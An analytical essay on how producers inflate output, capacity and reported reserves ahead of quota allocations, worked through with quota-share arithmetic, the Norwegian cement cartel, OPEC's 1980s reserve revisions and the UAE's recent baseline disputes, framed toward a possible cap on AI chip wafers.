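# How producers inflate output, capacity and claims before quotas, and what this implies for a cap on AI chips

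## How a quota based on past output rewards inflating it

A production quota is the most that a producer may make in a period under an agreement or a law. Governments and cartels use quotas to hold total output below the level that producers would choose, whether to raise prices, protect fish stocks or cut pollution. They often divide the total among producers in proportion to each one's baseline, a figure for its past output, capacity or emissions. The reference period is the year or years whose data set the baseline. Economists call it grandfathering when existing producers get their quotas or permits free on this basis. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), a paper on permit trading for AI companies, contrasts grandfathering with benchmarking, in which the regulator counts a company's current output and dictates only how efficiently the company should produce.

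Suppose a producer learns in January that next year's quotas will be based on this year's output. In an ordinary year, it would stop producing when one more unit no longer covered its cost. This year, that unit also earns it more of next year's quota, and perhaps of every quota after that. The additional quota is valuable because a cap makes the product scarce and keeps its price up. The extra profit from holding the right to produce under a cap is called the quota rent. A producer engages in baseline gaming when it raises its baseline to get a larger quota, and so more of this rent.

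OPEC's members, fishing fleets, European firms in the carbon market and Chinese makers of refrigerants have faced this choice, or something close to it. Chipmakers would face it if governments began to negotiate an AI wafer cap, an international ceiling on the number of silicon wafers (the discs on which factories make chips) used for AI chips each year. No such ceiling exists, so any account of how chipmakers would respond is an inference from other industries and from the arithmetic of quota shares.

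Producers can raise their baselines in several ways, which differ considerably in expense and in how easily an outsider can check them. One is claim inflation, which means reporting a higher figure without producing or building more. It takes little more than paperwork, though the producer risks a penalty. Sales records, tax returns and customs data will usually expose a false figure for past output, but a false figure for what a plant or an oilfield could produce is harder to refute, because even an honest figure rests on judgement.

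Output inflation means producing more in the reference period than would otherwise be profitable. The goods are real, so an auditor who counts them will confirm the baseline. The producer bears the cost in overtime, worn machinery, unsold stock or lower prices. An auditor cannot directly check why the producer made the goods, and a year of high demand looks much the same in the accounts.

In a capacity race, producers build plant, ships or wells early so that they count towards the baseline. This is generally the most expensive way to inflate a baseline, and its effects outlast the reference period because the added capacity remains. An inspector can confirm that a factory exists, but the output it could sustain over a year may still be disputed. Building early costs much less for a producer that meant to build anyway, since it pays only for building sooner. Most schemes therefore need a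 cutoff date, after which new output or capacity no longer counts. The usual remedies include setting an early cutoff and averaging over several years.

### The arithmetic of a share

Let Q be the cap, b one producer's baseline and B the sum of all the baselines. Then

quota = Q × b / B

If the producer adds a unit to b, it adds a unit to B as well, so part of the gain cancels itself. Differentiating the quota with respect to b gives Q/B − Q × b/B². With s = b/B for the producer's share of all baselines, this simplifies to

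gain in quota per extra unit of baseline = (Q / B) × (1 − s)

Q/B is the rate at which baseline turns into quota, and (1 − s) removes the part of the new quota that the producer takes from itself. A producer with nearly the whole industry gains almost nothing by inflating, because there is hardly anyone else to take quota from, while a very small one gains quota at close to the full rate of Q/B.

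Suppose three producers, A, B and C, have outputs of 60, 30 and 10, and the cap is 80. The table gives their quotas under honest baselines and under various kinds of inflation.

| Baselines | Quota of A | Quota of B | Quota of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 30, 10 (nobody inflates) | 48.0 | 24.0 | 8.0 |
| 60, 30, 20 (C adds 10) | 43.6 | 21.8 | 14.5 |
| 60, 40, 10 (B adds 10) | 43.6 | 29.1 | 7.3 |
| 70, 30, 10 (A adds 10) | 50.9 | 21.8 | 7.3 |
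| 72, 36, 12 (all add 20%) | 48.0 | 24.0 | 8.0 |

Ten extra units of baseline raise the quota of the smallest producer, C, by about 6.5 units and that of the largest, A, by only 2.9. The first extra unit also benefits C most, adding 0.72 of a unit to its quota, compared with 0.56 for producer B and 0.32 for A. If every producer inflates its baseline by 20%, their shares and quotas stay the same, so the industry has spent money on twenty extra units of baseline without anyone gaining quota. Still, no producer can safely abstain, because others may inflate. A, for example, loses 4.4 units of quota if it stays honest while C adds ten units to its baseline.

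A small producer gains more quota than a large one for each unit it adds to its baseline, but not for each percentage point. If C raises its baseline by 10%, it gains 0.7 of a unit of quota. If A does the same, it gains 1.8, because 10% of A's output is six units and 10% of C's is one. A large producer may therefore gain more quota when producers inflate their baselines by a percentage, for example by making a generous assumption about how many days a year a plant can run.

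When one producer inflates its baseline, the return on inflating also rises for a rival with more than half of the total baseline and falls for any other rival. After C has added its ten units, A's gain from a first extra unit rises slightly, from 0.32 to 0.33, while producer B's falls from 0.56 to 0.53. The effect is small here, but it is relevant to any industry with a leader as large as TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker.

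All of this assumes that the cap is a fixed quantity. Negotiators often start from a percentage instead, and agree, for example, that everyone will cut to 80% of baseline. The cap then depends on total baselines, so B drops out of the formula. Each quota is 0.8 × b, and every producer, whatever its size, gains 0.8 of a unit per extra unit of baseline. Inflation now raises the cap instead of taking quota from rivals. If all three producers inflate by 20%, total quotas come to 96, a cut of 4 units from 100 instead of the intended 20. The larger total also lowers the price. This hurts a dominant producer most because it sells the most units, so the same gain in quota is worth less to it. If the negotiators notice the inflation and lower the percentage until quotas add up to 80 again, the cap is in effect fixed, and the small producer again gains more quota per extra unit of baseline.

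Inflation pays when its cost per unit of baseline is below the gain in quota multiplied by the present value of the quota rent:

cost per unit < (Q / B) × (1 − s) × present value of the rent on one unit of quota

Suppose that a unit of quota earns a rent of 5 a year for ten years, which is worth about 33.6 today at a discount rate of 8%. Under the fixed cap of 80, C should then be willing to lose up to 24 on its first extra unit, and A up to about 11. If an extra unit loses 15, C will inflate and A will not. The limit falls with each unit added, and once C has added its ten units, the next is worth only about 20 to it. A producer that puts the chance of quotas at one half should accept only half of these losses. As quotas become less likely, expensive forms of gaming stop being worthwhile before cheap ones do, so a rumour of quotas may justify a false report but not a new factory.

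How long the incentive lasts depends on whether the regulator sets baselines once or keeps revising them. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey, distinguishes one-off grandfathering of carbon permits from "dynamic updating", in which each period's permits depend on output or emissions in the previous period. A one-off baseline rewards extra output only during the reference period, while updating rewards it every period. The survey also reports a comparison of ways to handle carbon permits in which updating caused much smaller welfare losses than auctions or one-off grandfathering, partly because the reward for producing offset some of the fall in domestic output. A regulator might want that effect where firms with market power already produce too little, but it works against a quota meant to hold output down.

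### Firms that compete in capacity and share sales

Economists have studied this incentive most closely in cartels that agree on prices or sales but leave each member free to build capacity. Fershtman and Muller (1986), in *Capital investments and price agreements in semicollusive markets*, call these markets semicollusive, where firms collude on things they can change quickly, such as price or market shares, while competing on things that change slowly, such as capacity.

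In 1994 Fershtman and Gandal published a model of firms that choose capacity separately before colluding on price, and *Semicollusion*, Steen and Sørgard's 2009 survey of the theory and evidence, builds on it. Two firms face a market in which the price equals 1 minus the quantity sold. Production costs nothing, but each unit of capacity costs γ, which is less than 1/4. After choosing their capacities, the firms agree on the price that maximises their joint revenue, which is 1/2. At that price they sell 1/2 in total for revenue of 1/4, and they divide the sales in proportion to capacity. Each firm therefore builds capacity until the last unit costs as much as the revenue it adds, which happens at 1/(16γ).

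With γ at 0.2, each firm builds capacity of about 0.31, or about 0.63 for the pair, but together they sell only 0.5, so a fifth of the capacity sits idle. Each firm earns 0.0625, compared with the 0.071 it would have earned if they had competed on price as well as capacity. The higher price makes market share more valuable, and the firms spend more than the added revenue on building capacity to win it.

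Building capacity takes a larger share of the cartel's revenue as the number of firms grows. For n firms, Steen and Sørgard give a capacity of (n − 1)/(4γn²) each. Multiplying by n and by γ gives the total spending on capacity, which is (n − 1)/n of the cartel's revenue. That is half of the revenue with two firms, two thirds with three and nine tenths with ten, though part of the spending is on plant that the firms do use. The firms can't solve this by promising not to collude on price later, because the promise would not be credible. Once the plants exist, colluding is more profitable than competing, and every firm knows this when it decides how much to build.

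A 1932 account by Bloch, quoted by Steen and Sørgard, describes this behavior in a real cartel, the German coal syndicate of the 1920s. The syndicate had technical experts determine each member's productive capacity at intervals, and it set the member's output as a percentage of that capacity. Bloch reports that members made great efforts to enlarge their mines' capacity, until the total was about 25% above the highest output of the boom. The experts' inspections presumably made it hard to report capacity that did not exist, but they did not discourage members from building more.

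Idle capacity alone is nonetheless weak evidence that a cartel's members are gaming their baselines. In a model by Osborne and Pitchik, firms build too much capacity even though no formula ties sales to it, because a firm that could flood the market gets a better deal when the members bargain over shares. Davidson and Deneckere reach a similar result in a repeated game, where firms use spare capacity to punish anyone who undercuts the agreed price. Attributing surplus capacity to a quota rule therefore requires knowing the rule and excluding other motives. In Dick's study of Japanese export cartels between 1950 and 1985, four of twelve cartelised industries performed well, and three of those four had limits on quantity or capacity as well as a minimum price. That fits the theory, but twelve industries are a small sample.

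### Norwegian cement before the 1968 merger

The best-documented example comes from Norway, where a cement cartel operated legally and left good records. Röller and Steen (2006), in the *American Economic Review* article *On the Workings of a Cartel*, used data on the cartel's prices, production and exports to estimate the effects of its sharing rule. The working-paper version (Röller and Steen 2005) traces the cartel to a price war in the early 1920s, when Norwegian capacity was almost twice domestic demand. In 1923 the producers set up a joint sales office, which decided how much cement to sell in Norway and gave each firm a share of those sales equal to its share of total Norwegian capacity. The office did not limit capacity. Because cement is hard to store in bulk and the kilns ran full, capacity and production were effectively the same, and firms exported whatever they made beyond their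 domestic quotas at the world price.

The firms applied the rule strictly. In 1964 Christiania Portland Cementfabrikk, one of the two large producers, delivered 54,000 tonnes to customers of the other, Dalen. Dalen had better port facilities, so it exported the same amount in Christiania's place, and Christiania compensated Dalen based on export prices.

Röller and Steen derive a condition for how much each firm will build, and it has the same form as the rule above for when inflation pays. In the present notation it reads

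(Q / B) × (1 − s) × (P − R) = c − R

Here Q is domestic sales, B is total capacity, P is the domestic price, R is the export price and c is the cost of one more tonne, including the kiln. The quota rent is P − R, the extra amount a tonne earns at home rather than abroad. The cost of inflating the baseline is c − R, the loss on exporting a tonne. No present value appears because capacity and quota belong to the same period in the model. This is the fixed-cap case, since domestic sales do not depend on how much capacity the firms have built. With three equal firms and about 40% of production exported, roughly the position in the late 1960s, an extra tonne of capacity brought its owner 0.4 of a tonne in domestic quota, which was worth a loss of up to 40% of the gap between the home and export prices.

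A textbook chapter, LibreTexts' *Cartels and Deadweight Loss*, works through the race with illustrative numbers. If each of three firms starts with a capacity of 1.2 million tonnes, any one of them would do best to expand to 1.34 million. Once the others expand too, each firm's best capacity is somewhat lower, and all three settle at 1.30 million. Total capacity is then 3.89 million tonnes, of which the home market takes 3.15 million.

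The actual surplus was proportionally larger. Between 1955 and 1968, Norwegian production rose by 150% and consumption by 50%. Exports reached about 828,000 tonnes in 1968, roughly what the whole industry had produced in 1955. In the model, a single owner would have exported nothing, so Röller and Steen treat these exports as overproduction.

Röller and Steen argue against two other explanations. They doubt that the firms overestimated demand, because a detailed forecast that Christiania made in 1957 put Norwegian consumption in 1967 at 1.35 million tonnes, and the actual figure was 1.358 million. They also doubt that the firms built spare capacity to keep foreign producers out, because producers elsewhere in Europe should then have expanded at the same time for the same reason, and they did so much later. Both arguments are persuasive, especially the one about the forecast. Röller and Steen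 say less about the size of kilns. The largest kilns that the firms installed in 1966 and 1967 could each make 500,000 tonnes a year, more than a third of national consumption, and kilns that large will leave a small country with some surplus for a while under any rule. This could explain part of the late jump in exports, but hardly the growth that ran through the whole decade.

The timing is another difficulty, because the sales office dates from 1923 but the surge came only after 1955. Röller and Steen point out that after the Second World War the government rationed imported equipment and firms needed permission to expand, until the controls ended in the mid-1950s. This explains the late 1940s but not the 1930s, when the office was already operating and exports fell from more than half of production to about a tenth. Steen and Sørgard's *Semicollusion in the Norwegian Cement Market* applies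 a different test to the longer period from 1927 to 1982. Firms that also coordinated their capacity would export less when the home market grew, since they would divert cement to it. Firms racing for quota would export more, because a larger home market makes each share of it worth more. Exports followed the second pattern from 1956 to 1967 but not before the war, when, as Steen and Sørgard note in their survey, the home market was still small. So the sharing rule set off a race only once the home market was valuable. This fits the formula, under which firms have little reason to race when the rent is low or B is already far above Q.

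The claim that the exports lost money depends on an estimate of cost. Röller and Steen had no direct figures for the full cost of an extra tonne, so they inferred it by assuming that the firms obeyed the condition above and solving for c. The inferred cost is above the export price in every year, as their model requires, but this is a weak test because the formula must give that result whenever the domestic price exceeds the export price. A comparison with accounting data is stronger evidence. The inferred cost has a correlation of 0.96 with an index of spending on wages, energy and materials, and of 0.59 when they compare year-to-year changes, which removes the common downward trend. This confirms that the estimate moves with costs. It is weaker evidence about the level of costs, because the index leaves out capital, and whether the exports paid for themselves depends on the cost of the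 kilns.

Lorange, who studied the merger in 1973, reported that in the firms' talks of the early 1960s there was much dissatisfaction with the lack of coordination in building capacity, and that the parties soon saw large benefits in a full merger. They merged to form Norcem in 1968, the year their existing agreement ran out.

Röller and Steen estimate that a merger at the outset would have raised the producers' profits by 189 million kroner over 1955 to 1968, at 1985 prices, which is a fair measure of what the sharing rule cost them. Their customers would have lost 285 million, because the cartel sold more cement at home than a monopolist would have. The sales office compared each domestic sale with the low export price rather than the higher production cost, so it accepted a lower domestic price. By 1968 the export losses were so large that the merger raised Norwegian welfare by 11 million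 kroner that year, even though consumers paid more. Competition among the three firms would have raised it by 131 million.

Competition would also have cost the Norwegian producers 669 million kroner over the whole period, so the race for quota used up only part of the cartel's gains. The two firms in Fershtman and Gandal's model fared worse, earning less when they colluded on price than when they did not collude.

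The sales office kept tying shares to current capacity, so the cement case shows what updating does over many years, but not how producers behave in a short rush before a single cutoff date. It also shows that surplus capacity can remain long after the rule ends. The highest yearly export figure in Röller and Steen's data, which run to 1982, is 1.2 million tonnes. This is well above the 1968 figure, so exports kept growing for a time after the merger had removed any reason to compete for shares. Norcem closed surplus kilns during the 1970s, and according to LibreTexts, production and consumption did not come back into balance until the early 1980s.

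## OPEC's reserve revisions in the 1980s

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) first gave each of its thirteen members a production quota in March 1982. Demand for its oil was falling because importing countries were using less oil and Mexico, Britain and Norway were selling more. Ministers agreed on a ceiling of 18 million barrels a day and divided it among the members. The petroleum engineer Rafael Sandrea writes in *OPEC's challenge* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2003) that they based each country's share on its output capacity.

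A year later OPEC lowered the ceiling to 17.5 million barrels a day and gave Saudi Arabia no official quota. Instead, the country was to act as the "swing producer", raising or cutting output as the market required. According to *A Study on the Role of Saudi Arabia as a Swing Producer* (Kang, 2012), several members exceeded their quotas and sold at a discount, and by August 1985 Saudi output had fallen to 2.34 million barrels a day, less than a quarter of its 1980 level. The Saudis then gave up the role and raised production. The average oil price fell from about $28 a barrel in 1985 to $14 in 1986, according to MERIP, a magazine on the Middle East. OPEC suspended the old quotas in 1986, and its members had to negotiate new ones. Most of the jumps in reported reserves date from the years around these talks.

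Proven reserves are the oil that a country can recover from known reservoirs with reasonable certainty, at current prices and with current methods. The figure depends on several judgements, including how much oil the rock holds and what fraction of it will be recovered. If a field holds 100 billion barrels, raising the assumed recovery from 30% to 45% adds 15 billion barrels to reserves without anyone drilling a well. Many OPEC members also treated the underlying data as a state secret, so outsiders had little to check a new figure against.

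### The size and timing of the jumps

Ali Hussain, who worked in OPEC's economics and finance department from 1981 to 1986, lists the largest revisions in *Market gives OPEC opportunity to improve oil reserves data* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2005). The table shows, in billions of barrels, each increase, the reserve figure the country later reported without change, and the oil it pumped while that figure stayed the same.

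| Country | Year of the jump | Increase | Later unchanged figure | Oil produced meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 1984 | 26 | 96.5 (1991–2002) | 7.8 |
| UAE | 1986 | 64 | 98.1 (1987–95) | 6.7 |
| Iran | 1986 | 34 | 92.9 (1986–93) | 8.3 |
| Iraq | 1987 | 28 | 100 (1987–95) | 4.3 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1988 | 85 | about 261 (1991–97) | 20.9 |
| Total | | 237 | | 47.9 |

Other accounts give different dates and sizes for some of the jumps. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Estimated Oil Reserves, Selected OPEC Countries, 1980-1991*, which uses US government data, puts Kuwait's jump in 1985, Iraq's in 1988 and Saudi Arabia's in 1990. A one-year difference may only mean that one series dates a figure to the end of December and another to the start of January, but that would not explain the two-year difference for Saudi Arabia. In the same data, Iraq's reserves rose from 47 to 100 billion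 barrels in a single step, an increase of 53 billion where Hussain gives 28 billion, and Saudi Arabia's rose by 88 billion. Sandrea adds Venezuela to the countries that revised heavily and puts the growth in OPEC's total reserves over the decade at 80%.

The pattern is odd whichever dates are right. The increases were sudden, no large new fields explain them, and the price of oil was falling, which should if anything have reduced the amount worth recovering. For years afterwards the figures hardly moved, while the five countries pumped about 48 billion barrels. For the figures to be accurate, new finds or better recovery would have had to replace production almost exactly every year. It is much more likely that nobody was updating the estimates. That is a reason to distrust the figures, though a country can make an honest estimate and then fail to update it.

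The revised figures for Kuwait, the UAE, Iran and Iraq are also suspiciously close, all between 92.9 and 100 billion barrels. Their earlier figures were much further apart. Subtracting each increase from the revised figure gives roughly 34 billion for the UAE, 59 billion for Iran, 70 billion for Kuwait and 72 billion for Iraq. Countries watching each other's claims would have converged like this, though four separate geological surveys could have produced the same result.

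Of these five countries, only the UAE clearly stood to gain from the revisions if quotas ever followed reserves. Its share of the group's reported reserves rose from about 8% to 15%, while Iran's did not change and Kuwait's and Iraq's fell by about two percentage points each. Saudi Arabia began with about 43%. Its share would have fallen to 31% after the other four revised, but its own revision brought it back to 40%. The 237 billion barrels of additional reserves therefore left most of the relative positions roughly where they had been, much as when every producer in the earlier example added 20% to its baseline.

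### Whether reserves ever set a quota

Hussain says that a country's quota at the time depended in part on its reserves, and *The Geography of Transport Systems* calls quotas a function of reported reserves. Hussain's years at OPEC make his account somewhat more credible. But neither source identifies an agreement with such a rule, and reports from the meetings suggest that the members only discussed one.

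In 1986 a committee of technical experts from all thirteen OPEC countries considered some 23 possible criteria for setting quotas. According to Papers Past's *Oil's big two want quotas up*, a New Zealand newspaper report, the committee narrowed them to about six: reserves, production capacity, past output, population, domestic consumption and production costs. Sandrea's list for that year has eight, adding dependence on oil exports and foreign debt. Ministers hoped to give each country a percentage of the ceiling that would stay fixed as the ceiling rose and fell. A country that won a larger percentage would therefore have kept it indefinitely, which would have been far more valuable than a few months of extra sales.

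Every criterion for setting quotas had opponents. Members complained that using capacity favoured countries rich enough to keep idle wells, that using population would give some countries more quota than they could pump, and that allowing for debt would reward bad management. They objected to using reserves because the data were secret and a new discovery could suddenly change everyone's share. They also saw that counting past output would encourage producers to inflate it by pumping more when demand was high.

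The search for a formula broke down at a meeting in Geneva that October. On the meeting's fifteenth day, the Los Angeles Times' *OPEC Splits on Extra Production* (1986) reported that the Saudis had demanded a complete overhaul of the quotas, but the ministers could not agree on the criteria. They had moved on to dividing an additional 200,000 barrels a day, and Kuwait infuriated poorer members by wanting 90,000 of them. In December the ministers settled for what they called a uniform cut of 7%, which Iraq refused to sign. Two years later, MEES's *New Study Focuses on Implicit Criteria for Quota Allocation* (1988), from a trade newsletter on Middle Eastern oil, reported that attempts at a "scientific" formula had failed.

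If reserves had influenced the bargaining informally, the countries that revised theirs upwards should have gained quota share. The next table compares the quotas of late 1984, when, by Hussain's dating, only Kuwait had revised its reserves, with those that the ministers agreed in November 1988. The earlier figures come from Kang and the later ones from the Los Angeles Times article *OPEC Agrees on Quotas, Cut in Production*. Quotas are in millions of barrels a day.

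| Country | Quota, 1984 | Share | Quota, 1988 agreement | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 4.353 | 27.2% | 4.524 | 24.5% |
| Iran | 2.300 | 14.4% | 2.640 | 14.3% |
| Iraq | 1.200 | 7.5% | 2.640 | 14.3% |
| UAE | 0.950 | 5.9% | 0.988 | 5.3% |
| Kuwait | 0.900 | 5.6% | 1.037 | 5.6% |
| Eight other members | 6.297 | 39.4% | 6.671 | 36.1% |

Iraq was the only one of the five whose share grew, and it had leverage besides its reserve revision. It had refused any quota below that of Iran, its enemy in an eight-year war, and was already pumping about 2.7 million barrels a day. The other members gave up part of their shares to bring it back into the agreement. The UAE lost share even though its revision was by far the largest relative to its size. The comparison is a poor test for Saudi Arabia, whose revision came in the same year as the new quotas or later. Still, according to MERIP,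 the Saudis had been demanding a guaranteed quarter of OPEC's output since the price crash of 1986, and threatened to flood the market again if they didn't get it.

Later attempts to find a hidden formula in the quotas have not supported the claim. Al‐Osaimy and Yahyai (2003), in *The importance of weighted variables to OPEC's production quota allocation*, ran a regression on six national characteristics with data from 1982 to 2001 and found that the weights changed with the period they chose. A stable rule would have produced more stable weights. *OPEC production agreements* (2003), a listing by OPEC's Secretariat, mentions that the Secretariat had recently been studying the allocation criteria in depth, two decades after the first quotas.

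Sandrea's account fits the record better. He writes that members raised their "book" reserves in anticipation of a quota system. The increases were therefore a bet on a rule that was never adopted. Announcing a new reserve figure takes almost no money or effort, so the bet made sense even if the rule was unlikely. The timing roughly fits the UAE and Iran, which revised their reserves in the year of the experts' committee. It fits Kuwait less well, since Kuwait revised two years earlier, although quotas already existed by then and everyone expected to renegotiate them.

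### Were the old estimates too low?

The main rival explanation is that the earlier figures were too low and the new ones corrected them. Foreign companies had run the Gulf's oilfields until governments took them over, mostly in the 1970s. A company that already had enough oil to sell for decades had little reason to spend money proving more, and it might well have preferred not to publicise large reserves when the government wanted higher taxes. After nationalisation, the new owners could have reassessed the fields and found the companies' estimates too cautious.

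The way Saudi Arabia developed its oil gives some support for this. Kang cites the economist Morris Adelman's observation that in 1979 the kingdom was operating only fifteen of its fifty known fields. A country in that position could plausibly have more recoverable oil than it reported.

Later production is a better test, and for the UAE it favours the rival explanation. Kang, using BP figures, puts the country's reserves at 33 billion barrels in 1985. According to Hussain's figures, it pumped about 14 billion between 1987 and 2004. If output has since averaged 2.5 million barrels a day, the UAE will have pumped all 33 billion barrels by about now, and it is still a major producer. That average is a cautious assumption, since *OPEC frets as the gains go elsewhere*, a mid-1990s article in the trade magazine MEED, already put the country's theoretical capacity at 2.7 million. Some of this oil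 may have come from later discoveries, but the 1985 estimate was evidently too low. This does not show whether 98 billion was right.

Production is less conclusive evidence in other countries. Neither Saudi Arabia nor Iran has yet pumped more oil than its old reserve estimate. At its 1990s rate, Saudi Arabia would have pumped about 115 billion barrels since its revision, compared with an old estimate of about 175 billion. Iran would have pumped about 42 billion, compared with 59 billion.

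Sandrea argues the opposite, using the ratio of reserves to capacity. He calculates that OPEC members reported almost five times as much oil in reserve per barrel of capacity as other producers. But a country that deliberately limits production will have a high ratio even if it reports its reserves accurately. Without the 80% increase in reported reserves in the 1980s, OPEC's ratio would still have been nearly three times that of other producers. The revisions widened an existing gap, and the gap alone cannot show that they were false.

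Later evidence lends some support to Saudi Arabia's revision but casts doubt on Kuwait's. In January 2019 the Saudi government announced that the American consultants DeGolyer and MacNaughton had certified about 263 billion barrels in the area operated by Saudi Aramco, the state oil company. This makes it hard to dismiss the Saudi revision as pure invention, but it does not show that the kingdom had good grounds for its figure in 1988, because the later estimate followed three decades of new techniques and investment. For Kuwait, the newsletter *Petroleum Intelligence Weekly* reported in 2006 that internal records showed about 48 billion barrels, proven and unproven together, or roughly half the public figure. If that is correct, Kuwait had less oil left than even its pre-1984 estimate implied after subtracting the oil produced since.

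Both explanations are probably partly true, in proportions that vary by country. Low estimates can explain why reserves could be revised upward, but not why several countries revised them within a few years of each other or why the results were so similar.

### Reserves rose while capacity fell

Capacity was also one of the criteria, but members had let it fall. In 1989 the East-West Center, a research institute in Honolulu, completed a study for the US Department of Energy of how much oil OPEC could produce continuously. The Los Angeles Times' *New Study Says OPEC Oil Production Capacity Declined 36% Since 1979* reported that the study put the total at about 25 million barrels a day, down from 39 million. Kuwait's capacity had fallen from 3.3 to 1.7 million and Saudi Arabia's from 10.8 to 6.5 million, a drop of 40% (the newspaper printed 60%). Members had closed fields, cut back exploration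 and stopped projects that kept old reservoirs productive.

Estimates of the fall differ. An early 1990 estimate in MEES's *CIA Puts OPEC's Maximum Sustainable Capacity at 27.54mn b/d* (1990) would make it 29%. The Saudi figure looks low, since Los Angeles Times (1988) had reported Saudi output of 7 million barrels a day the previous autumn, which is more than the study's figure for Saudi capacity. Sandrea, using surveys by international agencies, estimates that capacity grew by 14% over the two decades to 2002. That implies about 25 million barrels a day in the early 1980s, so on his figures most of the decline must have come before then. No estimate shows capacity growing in the 1980s by anywhere near the 80% that members added to their reserves.

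The contrast alone does not prove that the reserve figures were false. Reserves measure oil in the ground, while capacity depends on the wells, pumps and pipelines that bring it up, so reserves can really increase while capacity falls. Demand for OPEC's oil had halved, from 31 million barrels a day to 15.5 million in 1985, and few governments would have paid to maintain wells they were not allowed to use. War had also damaged Iran's facilities.

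The contrast does show a difference in cost. Any hope members had that a formula would reward capacity was too weak to justify spending money on plant, whereas a larger reserve figure required no spending. Reserves were also safer to exaggerate than capacity, because a country that overstates its capacity can be asked to produce the oil. In 2003 Sandrea proposed testing capacity by having every member pump at its maximum for 30 days a year. No comparable test exists for oil that a country says it will recover over the next century.

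### The UAE pumps above its quota

Besides relying on its reserves, the UAE rejected its quotas and produced more than they allowed. In June 1988 its oil minister, Mana Saeed Oteiba, signed an agreement that gave his country 948,000 barrels a day, then announced that this was not its official quota. The Los Angeles Times' *OPEC Extends Its Current Ceiling on Production in a Win for Moderates* put the UAE's output at some 400,000 barrels a day above that level. The quota rose to 988,000 in November, and the UAE rejected that too. By 1989 it was producing 1.86 million barrels a day, nearly twice its quota, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Most OPEC Nations Log Output Gains in 1990*.

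OPEC had already let quotas follow output. At the end of 1982, Iran was pumping 2.7 million barrels a day on a quota of 1.2 million, and Libya and Venezuela were also far over their quotas. In March 1983 OPEC's ministers doubled Iran's quota and raised the other two. The three quotas rose by a total of 1.7 million barrels a day, even though the overall ceiling fell by half a million. The increases partly corrected an unrealistic starting point. The CIA's *OPEC Handbook Statistical Annex* shows that Iranian output fell from 5.2 million barrels a day in 1978 to 1.4 million in 1981, after a revolution and the outbreak of war, so a quota based on the latest year could hardly have lasted. Abu Dhabi's government could still have concluded that overproducing would lead to a larger quota.

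Overproduction won the UAE a larger quota in July 1990. By then, its overproduction and Kuwait's had added about a million barrels a day to the market, prices had slumped, and Iraq had moved 30,000 troops to the Kuwaiti border. Oil & Gas Journal's *OPEC Jacks Up Price Target, Oil Flow Quota* (1990) reported that the ministers raised the ceiling from 22.086 to 22.491 million barrels a day so that the UAE could have 1.5 million, the same as Kuwait. No other member's quota was cut. The UAE was still supposed to reduce its actual production, and Iraq's threats gave it good reason to comply. Iraq invaded Kuwait within days, so the agreement was never properly tested.

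How much of the UAE's overproduction was meant to win a larger quota is unclear. Unlike the Norwegian cement firms, the UAE made a profit on its extra output, and the immediate revenue would have been motive enough. The federal government also had trouble controlling production in the country's seven emirates. Whatever the motive, the UAE received an additional quota of 400,000 barrels a day after ignoring its old one for a few years, while the 64 billion barrels it added to its reserves had brought no visible reward.

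The July agreement also reserved any future increase in the ceiling for countries with spare capacity. Until then, each member had defended a fixed share of the total. OPEC's Secretariat had proposed the change the previous October, in MEES's *OPEC Secretariat Proposal for Quota Allocation* (1989). When the members next overhauled their quotas, in September 1993, they adjusted them towards current capacity, according to Sandrea. The UAE received 2.16 million barrels a day, more than twice its quota of five years before.

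By the mid-1990s the UAE had completed a programme to raise its sustainable production, and Kuwait was planning to add 400,000 barrels a day. Both had commercial reasons to invest, since Iraq was under embargo and demand was recovering. But extra capacity could now also help a country get a larger quota, and so could a generous estimate of its capacity. OPEC and its partners tried to solve this problem with their capacity audit of 2026.

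## The OPEC+ capacity audit and the baseline disputes of 2021 to 2026

Since 2016 OPEC has agreed its quotas with Russia and other outside producers, in an alliance known as OPEC+. The alliance used October 2018 output as the baseline for most members. According to PE Media Network's *OPEC set to strengthen its hand*, that was a month of high and fairly free production before a round of large cuts. Producers can't raise a baseline by pumping more after the month has passed, but the baseline goes out of date. Some members' fields declined by up to 8% a year, until those countries could no longer fill their quotas. The United Arab Emirates, by contrast, complained that its baseline did not reflect the capacity it was building.

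### The UAE builds, bargains and leaves

*UAE’s exit rattles OPEC’s grip on the oil market*, a Wood Mackenzie analysis by Flowers, Gelder and colleagues, puts the UAE's capacity at just under 4 million barrels a day in 2020 and 4.85 million in 2024. The country has committed $145 billion to its oilfields over the ten years to 2030, both to expand capacity and to keep existing output from falling. In 2021 its demand for a higher baseline stalled the OPEC+ talks. The other members eventually agreed to raise it by about 10%, from 3.17 million to 3.5 million barrels a day, starting in May 2022. The UAE won a further rise in June 2023, when the alliance also lowered the baselines of Nigeria and Angola. Angola left OPEC at the start of 2024.

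These gains did not keep up with the capacity being built. Halabi, Itayim and Calik report in the trade publication Argus that the UAE's quota for March 2026 was 3.41 million barrels a day, 30% below its stated capacity.

How much of the UAE's capacity stood idle depends on whose estimate of that capacity is right. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the energy department's statistical agency, estimates the UAE's effective capacity in 2025 at 4.2 million barrels a day in *UAE’s exit from OPEC+ reduced the group’s share of crude oil production* (2026), well below the 4.85 million the UAE claimed. OPEC's assessment was lower still. Bloomberg's *OPEC+ Reopens the Fraught Debate Over Its Members’ Oil Production Capacity* (2024) reported that the UAE's claim was almost a third above it, which implies roughly 3.7 million.

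Part of the gap may come from definitions. *No more quotas* (2026), an article in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, describes capacity as the most a country can produce on a given day. EIA (2025) defines effective capacity as the rate a country could reach within 90 days and then sustain without damaging its fields, after subtracting unplanned outages. A country can pump more on its best day than it can sustain for months. Still, Wood Mackenzie also uses the UAE's figure of 4.85 million. The dispute is about how much capacity the UAE added, since even the EIA found that the country expanded capacity while cutting output, according to PortNews' *UAE exit cuts OPEC+ share of global crude output* (2026).

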